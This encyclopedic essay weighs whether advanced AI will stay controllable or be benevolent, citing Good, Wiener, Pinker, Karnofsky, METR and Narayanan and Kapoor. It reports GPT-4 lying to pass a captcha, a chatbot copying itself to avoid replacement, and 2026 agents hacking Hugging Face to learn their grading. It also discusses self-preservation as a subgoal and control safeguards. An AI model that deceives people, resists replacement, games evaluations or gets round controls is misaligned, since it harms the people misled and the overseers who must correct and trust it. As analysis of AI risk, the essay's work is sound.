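# The assumptions that advanced AI will always be controllable or always be benevolent

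## What the two assumptions say

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, planning or proving theorems. Several companies say they want to build systems more capable than any person. A powerful AI might pursue, at people's expense, something that neither its developers nor its users asked for or authorised. Many accounts of the future leave out this possibility, often by assuming either that people will always be able to control AI or that AI will always be benevolent.

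Neither claim has an established name, so "permanent controllability" and "inevitable benevolence" are labels used here for convenience. Permanent controllability is the claim that people will be able to direct, correct, restrict and switch off every future AI system when they choose to, however capable it is and whatever goals it pursues. Inevitable benevolence is the claim that a sufficiently capable AI will necessarily treat people well, whether or not anyone could stop it.

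*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses a decision tree to break the probability of an AI catastrophe into steps. First, an AI arrives that does every economically valuable task better than people. It then takes over the important decisions, and people can no longer interfere. Finally, its goals either conflict with human flourishing from the start, or fit at first but stop fitting later because circumstances change and the system does not correct itself. A catastrophe requires all three steps, so either assumption would reduce its probability to zero. If AI is always controllable, the takeover cannot happen, whatever the AI's goals are. If AI is always benevolent, a takeover can happen without catastrophe, but this assumption has to rule out more: both goals that are bad from the start and good goals that later go bad.

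Neither assumption alone establishes that an AI will never act against people. Controllability supports that conclusion only if people also set the right restrictions beforehand or notice every unwanted action before it does harm. An agent that is easy to switch off could still delete a company's records in two seconds, before anyone intervenes. A benevolent system might overrule people for their own good, and whether that counts as acting against them is debatable.

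### Agency, training and alignment

Agency is the capacity to choose and carry out actions towards a goal without instructions for each step. It implies neither consciousness nor ill will. A chess program picks moves that lead to checkmate, and we can explain this without supposing that it feels anything or dislikes its opponent. Growiec and Prettner argue that a takeover likewise needs only a conflict of objectives, for example over energy or computing power. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, had already found that nearly all the serious writing on superhuman AI attributed the risk to indifference rather than to the hostility of robots in films.

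A tool answers or computes when someone uses it, while an agent plans and acts over many steps. A program that translates a paragraph on request is a tool. A program is an agent if, when told to find out why a website is slow, it reads the logs, edits the code, runs the tests and tries again when they fail. The same underlying model can do both, so the difference depends partly on how people deploy it.

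Most of today's best-known AI systems are language models, which are first trained to predict text. Developers take a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and run a huge amount of text through it. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers train it further on example instructions paired with good responses. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, people (or another model that stands in for them) score the answers, and the procedure adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and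 colleagues, 2025) credits this use of human feedback with making conversational systems such as ChatGPT possible. Newer "reasoning" models also learn from problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. To turn a model into an agent, developers run it in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software executes it and adds the result to the text, and the model writes the next command, until it finishes or someone stops it.

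Developers reward behaviour and never write a goal into the system by hand. They then have to infer from more behaviour what the system has come to pursue. Growiec makes the stronger claim, in *On visions of a good future for humanity in a world with artificial superintelligence* (2026), that even the creators of current models do not know the models' internal goals.

Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or humanity want it to pursue. Definitions differ on whose goals count. Amadori and colleagues describe the alignment problem as making AI act in line with its operators' goals, whereas Growiec and Prettner mean compatibility with the long-run flourishing of humankind. An AI that faithfully helps its operators rig an election is aligned by the first definition and badly misaligned by the second. In this debate, "benevolence" refers to alignment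 in the second sense.

Both assumptions cover all advanced AI, so they must hold even for superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking. Controlling a program that can outplan its supervisors is a different problem from controlling one that cannot.

### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who says that AI will never turn on us may mean any of three things: that AI has no agency, so it pursues no goals and cannot turn on us of its own accord; that it has agency but will stay controllable; or that it will be good even if it escapes control. Different evidence bears on each claim. If an agent finishes a week-long project unaided, that is evidence against the claim that AI has no agency, but not against the claim that it will stay controllable. If an agent evades its restrictions and defeats attempts to shut it down, that is evidence against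 permanent controllability, but someone could accept it and still believe that AI will be benevolent.

In ordinary speech, the word "tool" means both "has no aims of its own" and "does what I say", which makes the two ideas easy to confuse. In an online comment, Growiec contrasts "controllable tools" with "uncontrollable agents", and a survey of AI experts by Severin Field found two camps divided in much the same way. That pairing has no obvious place for a controllable agent, which AI companies are trying to build.

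Whether people can control a system with agency is a separate question from whether it is benevolent, and all four combinations are possible.

| | Benevolent | Not benevolent |
|---|---|---|
| **Controllable** | A research agent looks for new medicines, takes care not to harm patients, and halts when its supervisor tells it to. | An agent with no regard for people plans a coup because its operator ordered one. |
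| **Not controllable** | A system runs the world economy for human welfare, and nobody can overrule it. | A system that nobody can stop diverts electricity from cities to its own computers. |

Growiec and Prettner treat the uncontrolled but good case as their baseline optimistic scenario, which they call "cornucopia". In their model, the economy can only reach explosive growth if AI takes over the decisions, since human managers and officials would otherwise slow everything down to their own pace. The greatest wealth therefore requires giving up control, and the outcome then depends on the AI's goals. Growiec himself is doubtful. In *On visions of a good future*, he writes that he cannot imagine any concrete path to such a state. He also has an intuition, which he admits he cannot prove, that humanity's deepest goals include a refusal to give up control. If he is right, even a peaceful takeover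 by a generous AI could be a bad outcome.

A controllable AI with a harmful master deserves at least as much attention, because permanent controllability does not rule it out. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine", the view that whoever first builds superintelligence will gain decisive military and economic superiority. Central to this doctrine is the belief that the operators will be technically able to keep the system under control. If they are, the group in charge could override any existing political or military authority. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which, for instance, an engineer plants a hidden back door and takes command of the system. Even the state that wins the race may not keep its own constitution. If AI were always controllable, it would not act against people on its own account, but people could still use it against others, and a perfectly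 obedient superintelligence would make them far more dangerous.

### "Always" and "so far"

Each assumption also has weaker versions, and much of the dispute comes from switching between versions. "People will always control AI" is a claim about every system that anyone will ever build. "People have controlled AI so far" covers only the past. "People will usually control it" allows exceptions, and "people will control it if they take care" depends on a condition that might not hold. The main weaker version of the benevolence assumption is benevolence by default, the claim that ordinary training usually produces AI that cares about people, though it could fail.

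Growiec, who is about as worried about AI as anyone in his profession, grants in *On visions of a good future* that as of January 2026 AI was a tool that obeyed human decisions. He attributes this to AI not yet having agency comparable to humans' or the ability to carry out long-term plans. On his account, AI's good record so far depends on a limitation that developers are working hard to remove, so it is weak evidence about systems without that limitation. One can reject his forecast and still accept that a record supports a claim about the future only to the extent that whatever produced the record will still be there.

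Even if each AI system is very likely to stay controllable, the chance that all of them will can be much lower. If each of a hundred powerful systems independently had a 99 per cent chance of staying controllable, the probability that all hundred would do so is about 37 per cent. This figure is only an illustration, because real systems share designs and developers learn from failures, so the chances are not independent. But where a single uncontrolled system could do irreversible damage, knowing that systems are usually controllable is much less reassuring than it seems.

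Research on keeping control of AI is wasted effort if AI will always be controllable, but everything depends on that research if AI will be controllable only "if we take care". To document the belief that operators will keep superintelligence under control, Amadori and colleagues cite OpenAI's announcement of a research programme on aligning such systems. In it, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote that it was optimistic but "not guaranteed to succeed". This conditional hope is poor support for a doctrine that needs control as a premise. OpenAI has since dismantled the programme's team.

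Some authors limit their claims carefully, but others quote them without the limits. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is probably the best-known recent statement of the view that AI is a tool. They present their thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat the technology. None of these is a claim about every possible AI, so their thesis doesn't show that AI will always be controllable, and refuting that claim doesn't refute their thesis.

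If advanced AI is inevitably benevolent, it could not have turned out otherwise. Even if every AI ever built treated people well, that could still be due to luck or good engineering. The usual argument for inevitable benevolence is that morality is objective and that sufficiently intelligent minds will converge on it and obey it. Growiec describes and rejects this view, which conflicts with the orthogonality thesis (the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal). The benevolence must also last, because people need an AI that cares about humanity "forever and ever", as Growiec puts it. Growiec and Prettner give two reasons why a friendly system might not stay friendly. People may learn new facts which show that their original idea of a good goal was mistaken, and the system may modify itself or build a successor whose goals are slightly different. Benevolence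 by default does not solve either problem, though it is not meant to.

### Good's proviso and Growiec's remark

The statistician I. J. Good stated the condition openly in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good concluded that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*).

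Good wanted a superintelligent machine built. Gizmodo's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* points out that his paper opens by declaring that human survival depends on building one early. The same article complains that people who quote his famous sentence often drop its second half. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) does this too. Complacency is hardly likely to be the reason, since MIRI has spent years warning about this danger. Still, readers who see only the shortened sentence won't know that Good's promise came with a condition.

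Good does not argue that the condition in his proviso will hold. The proviso is also a little circular, because the machine must already be docile to tell us how to keep it docile. Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) quotes the passage and then denies that such a machine would be humankind's "tool". Good and Vinge disagreed about the prospects, and the proviso made their disagreement more definite.

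Commenting on the online post *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, Growiec wrote that his fellow economists typically assume, without saying so, that "all AI will always be normal technology, a tool in people's hands". Others can test and dispute a forecast that AI will remain a tool for thirty years. But an economist who builds this assumption into a model, by listing AI as capital along with lathes and lorries, has excluded the alternative without considering it.

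This is one man's impression from conversations, and he calls himself a "doomer", so it cannot show how common the assumption is. Other commenters under the post were divided. One argued that economists leave out AI systems that launch coups or start businesses because they do not expect AI to have such capabilities or dispositions, not because they confuse it with inanimate capital. Another pointed to a growing group of economists who study transformative AI, while a third, an economist, agreed with the complaint. The post's author replied that he objected only to economists who never consider the possibility of very powerful AI, not to those who consider it and judge it unlikely. The two groups can be hard to tell apart from their published work, since either might use a model that treats AI simply as capital.

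## The view that AI is a tool with no will of its own

The view that AI is just a tool is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wanted to prevent exaggerated ideas of its powers, so she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do whatever people know how to order it to do (text reproduced by Classics in the History of Psychology).

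She thought the engine could produce results that people did not already know. In the previous note, she pointed out that someone could make up an arbitrary law for a series and have the engine compute numbers that nobody would otherwise have thought of computing, although she expected little practical use from this. The engine could therefore surprise its users, but it could not begin anything itself, because a person had to know which operations were needed and order the engine to perform them.

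### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

A popular version of Lovelace's remark holds that only what someone put into a machine can come out of it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) rejected both this claim and the conclusion he said people drew from it, that a machine's makers could always interfere with it and change its course.

Wiener's main example was a program that played checkers. In the simplest design, the programmer gives the machine fixed numerical weights for factors such as pieces won and freedom of movement, and the machine plays the move with the highest total. A learning machine also reviews its past games, works out which weights would have best fitted the wins, and uses those from then on. After 10 to 20 hours of this, according to Wiener, it could clearly beat its programmer. He concluded that such machines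 escape the completely effective control of their makers. This claim is more modest than it sounds. The programmer could no longer predict what the machine would do next, but he still chose the factors it weighed and could switch it off at any time.

Wiener's argument about time has aged better. He allowed that people might in principle understand every part of a machine, but perhaps only long after it had finished its work. To stop a machine, someone must know that it needs stopping. Wiener compared the problem to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but he falls over because he cannot feel his body's position. The owner of a bottle factory that runs for maximum output may go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have halted production six months earlier. If people start a process that they cannot efficiently interrupt, Wiener wrote,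 they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really desire.

Arthur Samuel of IBM had written the best-known learning checkers program, so he knew the example firsthand. He replied in *Science* that September. In the extracts on Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, it puts out only what has been put in. In his view, any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from those by the programmer's rules. Samuel added that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

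Wiener and Samuel were partly addressing different questions. Wiener's bottle factory has no will, and it ruins its owner by doing what he told it to. Samuel could correctly reply that every surplus bottle follows from the owner's own intention. The owner is then to blame, but he may still not notice the problem in time. Blame does seem to have been Samuel's main concern. In comments he drafted two decades later, Samuel (1981) accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings". He expected computers to take over many tasks that people had thought of as human, but still denied that they posed the danger of an independent will.

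Samuel's choice between magic and an illusory will also leaves out a position many philosophers hold, that human actions have entirely physical causes and people still have wills. On that view, being a mechanism does not rule out having a will, so Samuel would need a further reason to say that machines can't have one.

### The argument from missing drives

Later writers supported this view by arguing that the desire for power comes from evolution. The psychologist Steven Pinker gives the best-known version in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, which he adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He says that people who fear a robot uprising confuse intelligence with motivation. Intelligence, in his account, is the ability to find new means to a goal, and it does not supply the goal. Humans also want to beat rivals and accumulate resources because natural selection, a competitive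 process, produced their brains. An engineer who designs a mind need not include those desires. Pinker says the result could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures who use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made the same case a year later in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American. They point out that female Asian elephants, which are among the most intelligent animals, live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Zador and LeCun infer that the desire to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They argue that AI systems never went through natural selection and so never needed a survival instinct, which leaves their intelligence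 free to "serve whatever goals we set for it".

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, argues in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that AI is not alive, so it wants nothing and has no goals, and that it is no more likely to come to life than a toaster. In his view, AI is mathematics, code and computers, which people build, own, use and control. AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) quotes him as calling the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". A category error is a mistake like asking what colour Tuesday is. If Andreessen is right, the idea of an AI turning on people makes no sense, and no experiment could support it.

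Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that artificial general intelligence, AI that could do practically any mental task a person can, is an illusion that distracts governments from real problems. He also argues that the evidence for machine autonomy is thin, a claim that further evidence could overturn. According to Malone's summary, AI cannot survive or act in the physical world on its own. Mueller prefers separate rules for each field, such as having doctors regulate medical AI, to a single AI law.

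The most careful recent restatement of this view is Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (April 2026), which revisits the transcripts behind two famous anecdotes. In one, the language model GPT-4 persuaded a worker on the website TaskRabbit to help it past a captcha (a puzzle meant to keep bots out) by claiming to have poor eyesight. The researchers had told it to hire somebody, given it an account and a false name, and prompted it when it lost track of the job. In the other, a chatbot copied itself to a new server when it learned that a company was about to replace it. The testers had instructed it to achieve its goal at all costs and had supplied an email explaining how the copying could work. Telling these stories without the instructions makes the systems look far more wilful than they were.

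*Quanta* also reports a theory of why AI wants nothing. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, starts from the living cell, which dies unless it keeps rebuilding itself from materials around it. Some things are therefore good for the cell and others bad. A chatbot's existence doesn't depend on what it writes, so nothing is at stake for it. Di Paolo can imagine a machine that does care, such as a robot whose skills fade when it doesn't use them and which overheats when it does. But that robot would make a poor worker, because it would put its own existence ahead of its owner's tasks. He used to ask his students whether they wanted an autonomous robot, since it would probably refuse to go to Mars.

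Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. An AI can act against people on its own account only if it wants something for itself.
2. Only a living thing, or something that natural selection has shaped, wants anything for itself.
3. AI systems are not alive and did not evolve, and whatever they pursue, people put there.
4. So no AI will act against people on its own account, and people are behind any harm that AI does.

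Most defences of the tool view use some part of this argument, but not every author accepts all of it. Di Paolo's robot would want things without having evolved, and Mueller relies more on the lack of evidence than on a theory of desire.

### Pursuing a goal without wanting anything

Acting towards a goal doesn't require desire or life. A heat-seeking missile feels nothing, but it still turns when its target turns, and it is no less dangerous to the pilot it is chasing. The same holds for systems that plan. Whether GPT-4 "wanted" to get past the captcha or only produced likely text, it told the worker a lie that moved the task forward, and the worker believed it.

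A defender of the tool view will answer that a missile's goal is the goal of whoever fired it. That is correct, so the question becomes where an AI's goals come from rather than whether it has desires. If an AI can acquire a goal that nobody authorised, it could pursue that goal without feeling anything.

An AI might come to protect itself because of the goal people gave it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work helped to found modern AI, told Quanta Magazine that a sufficiently intelligent agent will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. This is the simplest case of instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give an agent the same reasons to keep running and gain resources. The evolutionary argument doesn't answer this claim, because Hinton's agent would protect itself as a means to an end, without any instinct. The computer scientist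 Melanie Mitchell replied that intelligence doesn't work that way in people. In her example, someone who goes to fetch you a coffee doesn't first gather all the world's resources and make sure that nobody can stop him. This shows that a goal-directed being need not go to extremes. But people who fetch coffee also care about many other things, and it is an open question whether an AI would.

Di Paolo disagrees with Hinton, arguing that self-preservation has to come first and can't be a mere subgoal. That may be true of what it takes to care about one's survival, but a system could still block its own shutdown as a step in a plan, without caring. Mitchell herself seems to accept that AI's lack of desires offers limited protection. She told *Quanta* that if people give these systems access to the real world and to their bank accounts, the effects could be catastrophic "even if they're just role-playing".

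The evolutionary argument also proves less than Pinker, Zador and LeCun conclude from it. Pinker separates intelligence from goals in the same way as the orthogonality thesis, on which many people who fear AI rely. He is right that no law makes intelligent agents into conquistadors, but they need not be altruistic like shmoos either. His argument works well against anyone who thinks that a superintelligence must seek power simply because it is intelligent, but it doesn't show which goals engineers will produce. Zador and LeCun argue that because AI can serve any goal people set, even in the worst case robots "will remain under our command". That only follows if people can set goals reliably. LeCun has since proposed building guardrails into AI systems, which would be unnecessary if AI were obedient simply because it didn't evolve.

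### What goes into a trained system

Samuel wrote that nothing comes out of a machine that has not gone in. This could mean that everything a machine does has causes in its design and inputs, which is true, but just as true of people, whose behaviour has causes in their genes and upbringing. It could also mean that somebody knowingly chose each thing the machine does. That would be reassuring if it were true, but it is false for systems that learn.

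Samuel wrote only part of his checkers program's strategy. He chose the factors, and the program adjusted their weights. The developers of a modern neural network choose the training material and the scoring, but they don't choose the factors. Nobody at OpenAI wrote a rule telling GPT-4 to claim bad eyesight. *Quanta* explains the lie by noting that the internet has many accounts of how hard captchas are for visually impaired people, so a network trained on it was likely to produce that excuse. This is a good explanation of where the lie came from, but it also shows that "people put it there" means little if "it" includes everything that a large part of the internet makes likely.

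The same fact weakens the argument that AI has no drives because it did not evolve. Language models learn by predicting the writing of humans, who did evolve and whose writing is full of ambition and the fear of death. A model can pick up the patterns of behaviour that go with these without inheriting any instincts. The absence of evolution does not settle whether those patterns amount to stable goals.

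Some writers also wonder whether AI development is itself a kind of selection, since companies keep the versions that perform well and drop the rest. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper that takes up Zador and LeCun's argument, partly supports the optimists. It compares AI development to the domestication of animals, in which breeders can select for docility, but grants that the danger would be serious if AI systems came to reproduce and compete without human supervision. On this account, AI is likely to lack selfish drives as long as people do the selecting and select for the right traits, a much more conditional reassurance than Andreessen's.

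Pinker anticipated the worry that an AI might follow an instruction so literally that it causes a disaster. He thinks the stories about this refute themselves, because they require an AI that is smart enough to rewire human brains but too stupid to understand what its owners meant, when working out what a speaker means is part of being intelligent. He has turned out to be partly right. Language models are good at interpreting requests in context, and nobody seriously expects one to take "kill the light" literally.

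But Pinker's own distinction between thinking and wanting implies that an AI could understand what people want without being moved to do it. It might know what its developers intended and still pursue something else that their training happened to reward. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, rejects the tool view partly because trained systems have proved unpredictable. A better reply available to Pinker is that engineers develop technology in small steps, test it before they use it and fix what goes wrong. That is a reason to expect control to succeed, but it has no bearing on whether AI has goals.

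As a last resort, defenders of this view call any unwanted behaviour a malfunction, as Samuel's proviso allows. People say that a car whose brakes fail is defective, not that it has rebelled. Talking about AI this way is sensible, and it keeps responsibility with the manufacturer, where it probably belongs. But a failed brake doesn't look for a way round the driver's attempts to stop the car. If an AI system malfunctions by competently pursuing the wrong thing, people may find it harder to notice, stop and repair than a broken tool. How often this happens is an empirical question, and the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers during tests, are more relevant to it than any definition of "will". Those incidents came after both Mueller's article and the *Quanta* essay.

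### Will AI remain a tool?

Someone who gives up the whole argument about desire could still hope that people will build only tools. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the classic proposal in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a review of the institute that is now MIRI. One of his objections, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute seemed to neglect the difference between tool AI and agent AI. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he does but does not act to maximise anything. It displays a route, and the driver decides whether to take it.

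Karnofsky thought that a much more powerful AI could work in the same way. The program would predict the outcome of each possible action, score the outcomes by what the user had asked for, and report the best action. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the action. The tool's safety comes entirely from the person who can read the recommendation and reject it. After reading a draft, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, conceded that his colleagues had not yet written a clear answer to this point.

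Limiting an AI to recommendations offers less protection than it seems to. A programmer can turn the tool into an agent by changing its last step from "report" to "execute", and a user can do the same without changing the program by accepting every recommendation. A person can check a driving route at a glance, but not a plan with ten thousand steps in a science he doesn't understand.

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people will turn tool AIs into agents because agents are more useful. Having a person approve every step is slow and expensive, so a trading firm that waits for human approval loses to one that lets its program trade. He also argued that a system learns faster if it can choose which data to look at, which experiment to run or which line of calculation to follow. Even a developer who only wants a better tool therefore has an incentive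 to build an agent. Laws, liability or nervous customers could outweigh that incentive in some fields, and Google Maps is still mostly a tool. But the prediction would still matter if some tools never became agents.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed a different way to keep AI tool-like in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might design a bridge, another check the design for faults, and a third estimate the cost, and people would choose among the results. Even AI research could be automated this way, without any single system having long-term goals of its own. Drexler argued that people could have most of the benefits of superintelligence without building one all-purpose agent, though he did not claim that agents were impossible.

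Drexler's proposal is stronger than Karnofsky's because it explains how tools could do very large jobs. Its weakness is coordination, since something has to decide which service to call next. If people decide, Branwen's point about speed applies again, and if an AI decides, that AI is an agent. Drexler can answer that the coordinator could also have a fixed task and a budget, and many companies do run their AI systems within such limits. But they have moved away from his collection of specialists and towards general models that plan and act.

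METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task AI models can complete. Its testers record how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to a model. The model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a more than 270-fold increase in about three years.

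METR gives only a lower bound for the larger number because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In June 2026 it published figures for a later model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not regard them as robust. The hours refer to how long a person would need for a task, not how long the AI runs, and a model at its time horizon still fails half the time on tasks of that length. Tidy software tasks with a clear test of success may also be easier for AI than most office work. These caveats are far from enough to explain away the rise from 3.5 minutes.

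METR's figures measure how much a system can do unaided once someone has set it a task. They are not evidence that it has aims of its own, and an agent that completes two days' worth of programming may obey every instruction it receives. But Karnofsky's safeguard was a person who checks the answer before anything happens, and an agent on a job that long takes many actions between checks. Growiec attributed AI's obedience up to January 2026 partly to its inability to carry out long-term plans, and that inability is shrinking fast on METR's tasks.

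## The view that AI agents will stay under human control

Many people accept that AI systems will act as agents for days at a time with little supervision, but still expect humans to stay in charge. Although they don't have to argue that AI lacks desires, they do have to explain how people could direct, correct and stop an agent when they can't check every step it takes.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give the best-known explanation of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. They expect AI to become far more advanced than it was in 2025 and to do large tasks by itself. They still think people can and should remain in control of it, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

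### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. A program that plays perfect chess is very capable but has no power beyond the board, while a mediocre program that runs a city's water supply has a great deal. They describe the usual worry as being that growing capability will give AI systems more and more power, until people lose control and can no longer direct, correct or stop them. They accept that capability will probably keep increasing. They say people who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep very capable systems from becoming powerful, and so rely on alignment to make powerful systems safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power, whatever goals those systems pursue.

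Much of an AI's power depends on things that people can grant or withhold, such as passwords, bank accounts and legal authority. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that an AI cannot overcome external limits like these just by improving its own design. But some capabilities let an AI get power without permission. A system that is good enough at hacking does not need to be given a password, and one that is good enough at persuasion can talk someone into handing it over.

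Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in their original essay that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that evolution never selected humans for forecasting skill, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability doesn't have a fixed biological ceiling, because people extend it with tools, including AI. They think the fair comparison is between AI and people who use AI. This is a good answer to Alexander's point about evolution, but it makes human control depend on the AI that people use. If the AI they use to check other AI is unreliable, people may do no better with it than without it.

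Their other main argument is that AI will spread slowly. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing products from it, and the long process of people and organisations learning to use those products. Electric dynamos had little effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factories had to change their layout and working practices before they benefited from electricity. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because letting them learn from crashes would have been unsafe. Even free software spreads more slowly than it seems to. According to the guide, almost a year after "thinking" models appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day.

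Slow adoption would help people keep control, because they could see small failures and correct them before giving AI more authority. But it delays only the power that people hand over. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI before doing harm. They mean human attackers, but an AI agent that breaks into a computer on its own initiative doesn't have to wait either.

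### Ordinary means of control

Narayanan and Kapoor think discussions of control focus too much on two extremes. One is to align the model and leave the safety decisions to it. The other is to have a person approve every action. Like Branwen, they expect this second approach to lose out to faster competitors in most settings unless the person becomes a rubber stamp. Engineers already use methods between these extremes for other complex systems.

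Suppose a company has an AI agent pay its invoices. Under the principle of "least privilege", the agent gets access to one payments account and nothing else. A circuit breaker halts all payments if the day's total passes a set limit. The bank holds each payment for 24 hours so that staff can reverse it, and a monitoring program alerts them to unusual recipients. Auditors test the arrangement before the company uses it and again every few months. These safeguards don't require the agent to have good intentions, and a person only needs to step in occasionally. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of supervising AI in this way and specifying what it should do.

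Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to pay for measures to control AI mainly because badly controlled AI makes too many costly errors, and they expect regulation to fill the gaps. Their best evidence is the self-driving car industry. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety, whereas Cruise lost its licence after a more aggressive rollout and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They also give social media as a counterexample. Companies competed to make their feeds more compelling, and neither customers nor regulators did much to restrain them, partly because it is hard to prove that a feed caused a particular harm. Which of these industries AI resembles will probably depend on how it is used. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI, which is a large omission in any argument that people will stay in control of AI in general.

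For the harms that these measures don't prevent, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their account of AI's slow effect on jobs but thought AI's dangers justified "extraordinary" government action, such as restrictions on which models companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan answered in their May 2026 essay that such restrictions depend on a single chokepoint. They estimated that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restrictions gain little time. Society could instead find and repair software flaws in hospitals and power grids, and screen orders for synthetic DNA, which would help whether the attacker was a person, a state or a machine.

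Resilience is a sensible policy, but it doesn't control AI. It makes an uncontrolled system less dangerous, provided that society can recover from the harm. Anyone who relies on it accepts that some systems may escape control.

### The revision of September 2026

In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They became more cautious after the summer of 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published that September, they argue that known methods of control would have prevented the attack and that OpenAI failed to use them. But they write that control is "not a solved problem" and that people will be able to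 control more capable agents only if they invest enough in control. They describe themselves as cautiously optimistic.

They admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity, and paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. The last admission is the most damaging to their original argument, which placed the risks mainly in the use of AI and drew much of its optimism from the slow spread of that use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so before slow adoption could offer any protection.

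Narayanan and Kapoor find some support for their view in the same events. They had expected AI's dangers to grow gradually, and the misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. This is somewhat encouraging, though an agent that hid its traces well would not appear among the known incidents. The public reacted fiercely, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave open whether companies will change their behaviour.

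### Guardrails and "humanist superintelligence"

Yann LeCun, who argued alongside Anthony Zador that AI has no drive to dominate, hopes to build obedience into the way an agent makes decisions. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes a machine with a "world model", a learned component that predicts the results of each possible action. A second component scores how bad each predicted outcome is, and the machine looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total score. Engineers hard-wire part of the scoring so that later learning cannot change it. LeCun has since called this approach "objective-driven AI" and the parts of the score meant for safety "guardrails".

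A kitchen robot, for example, might have the objective of making dinner and a guardrail against moving a knife quickly near a person. It would reject any plan that it predicted would break the guardrail, even if that plan would make dinner faster. Users couldn't get around the guardrail with a cleverly worded request, as they often can with a chatbot's training, because the robot would check every plan against it.

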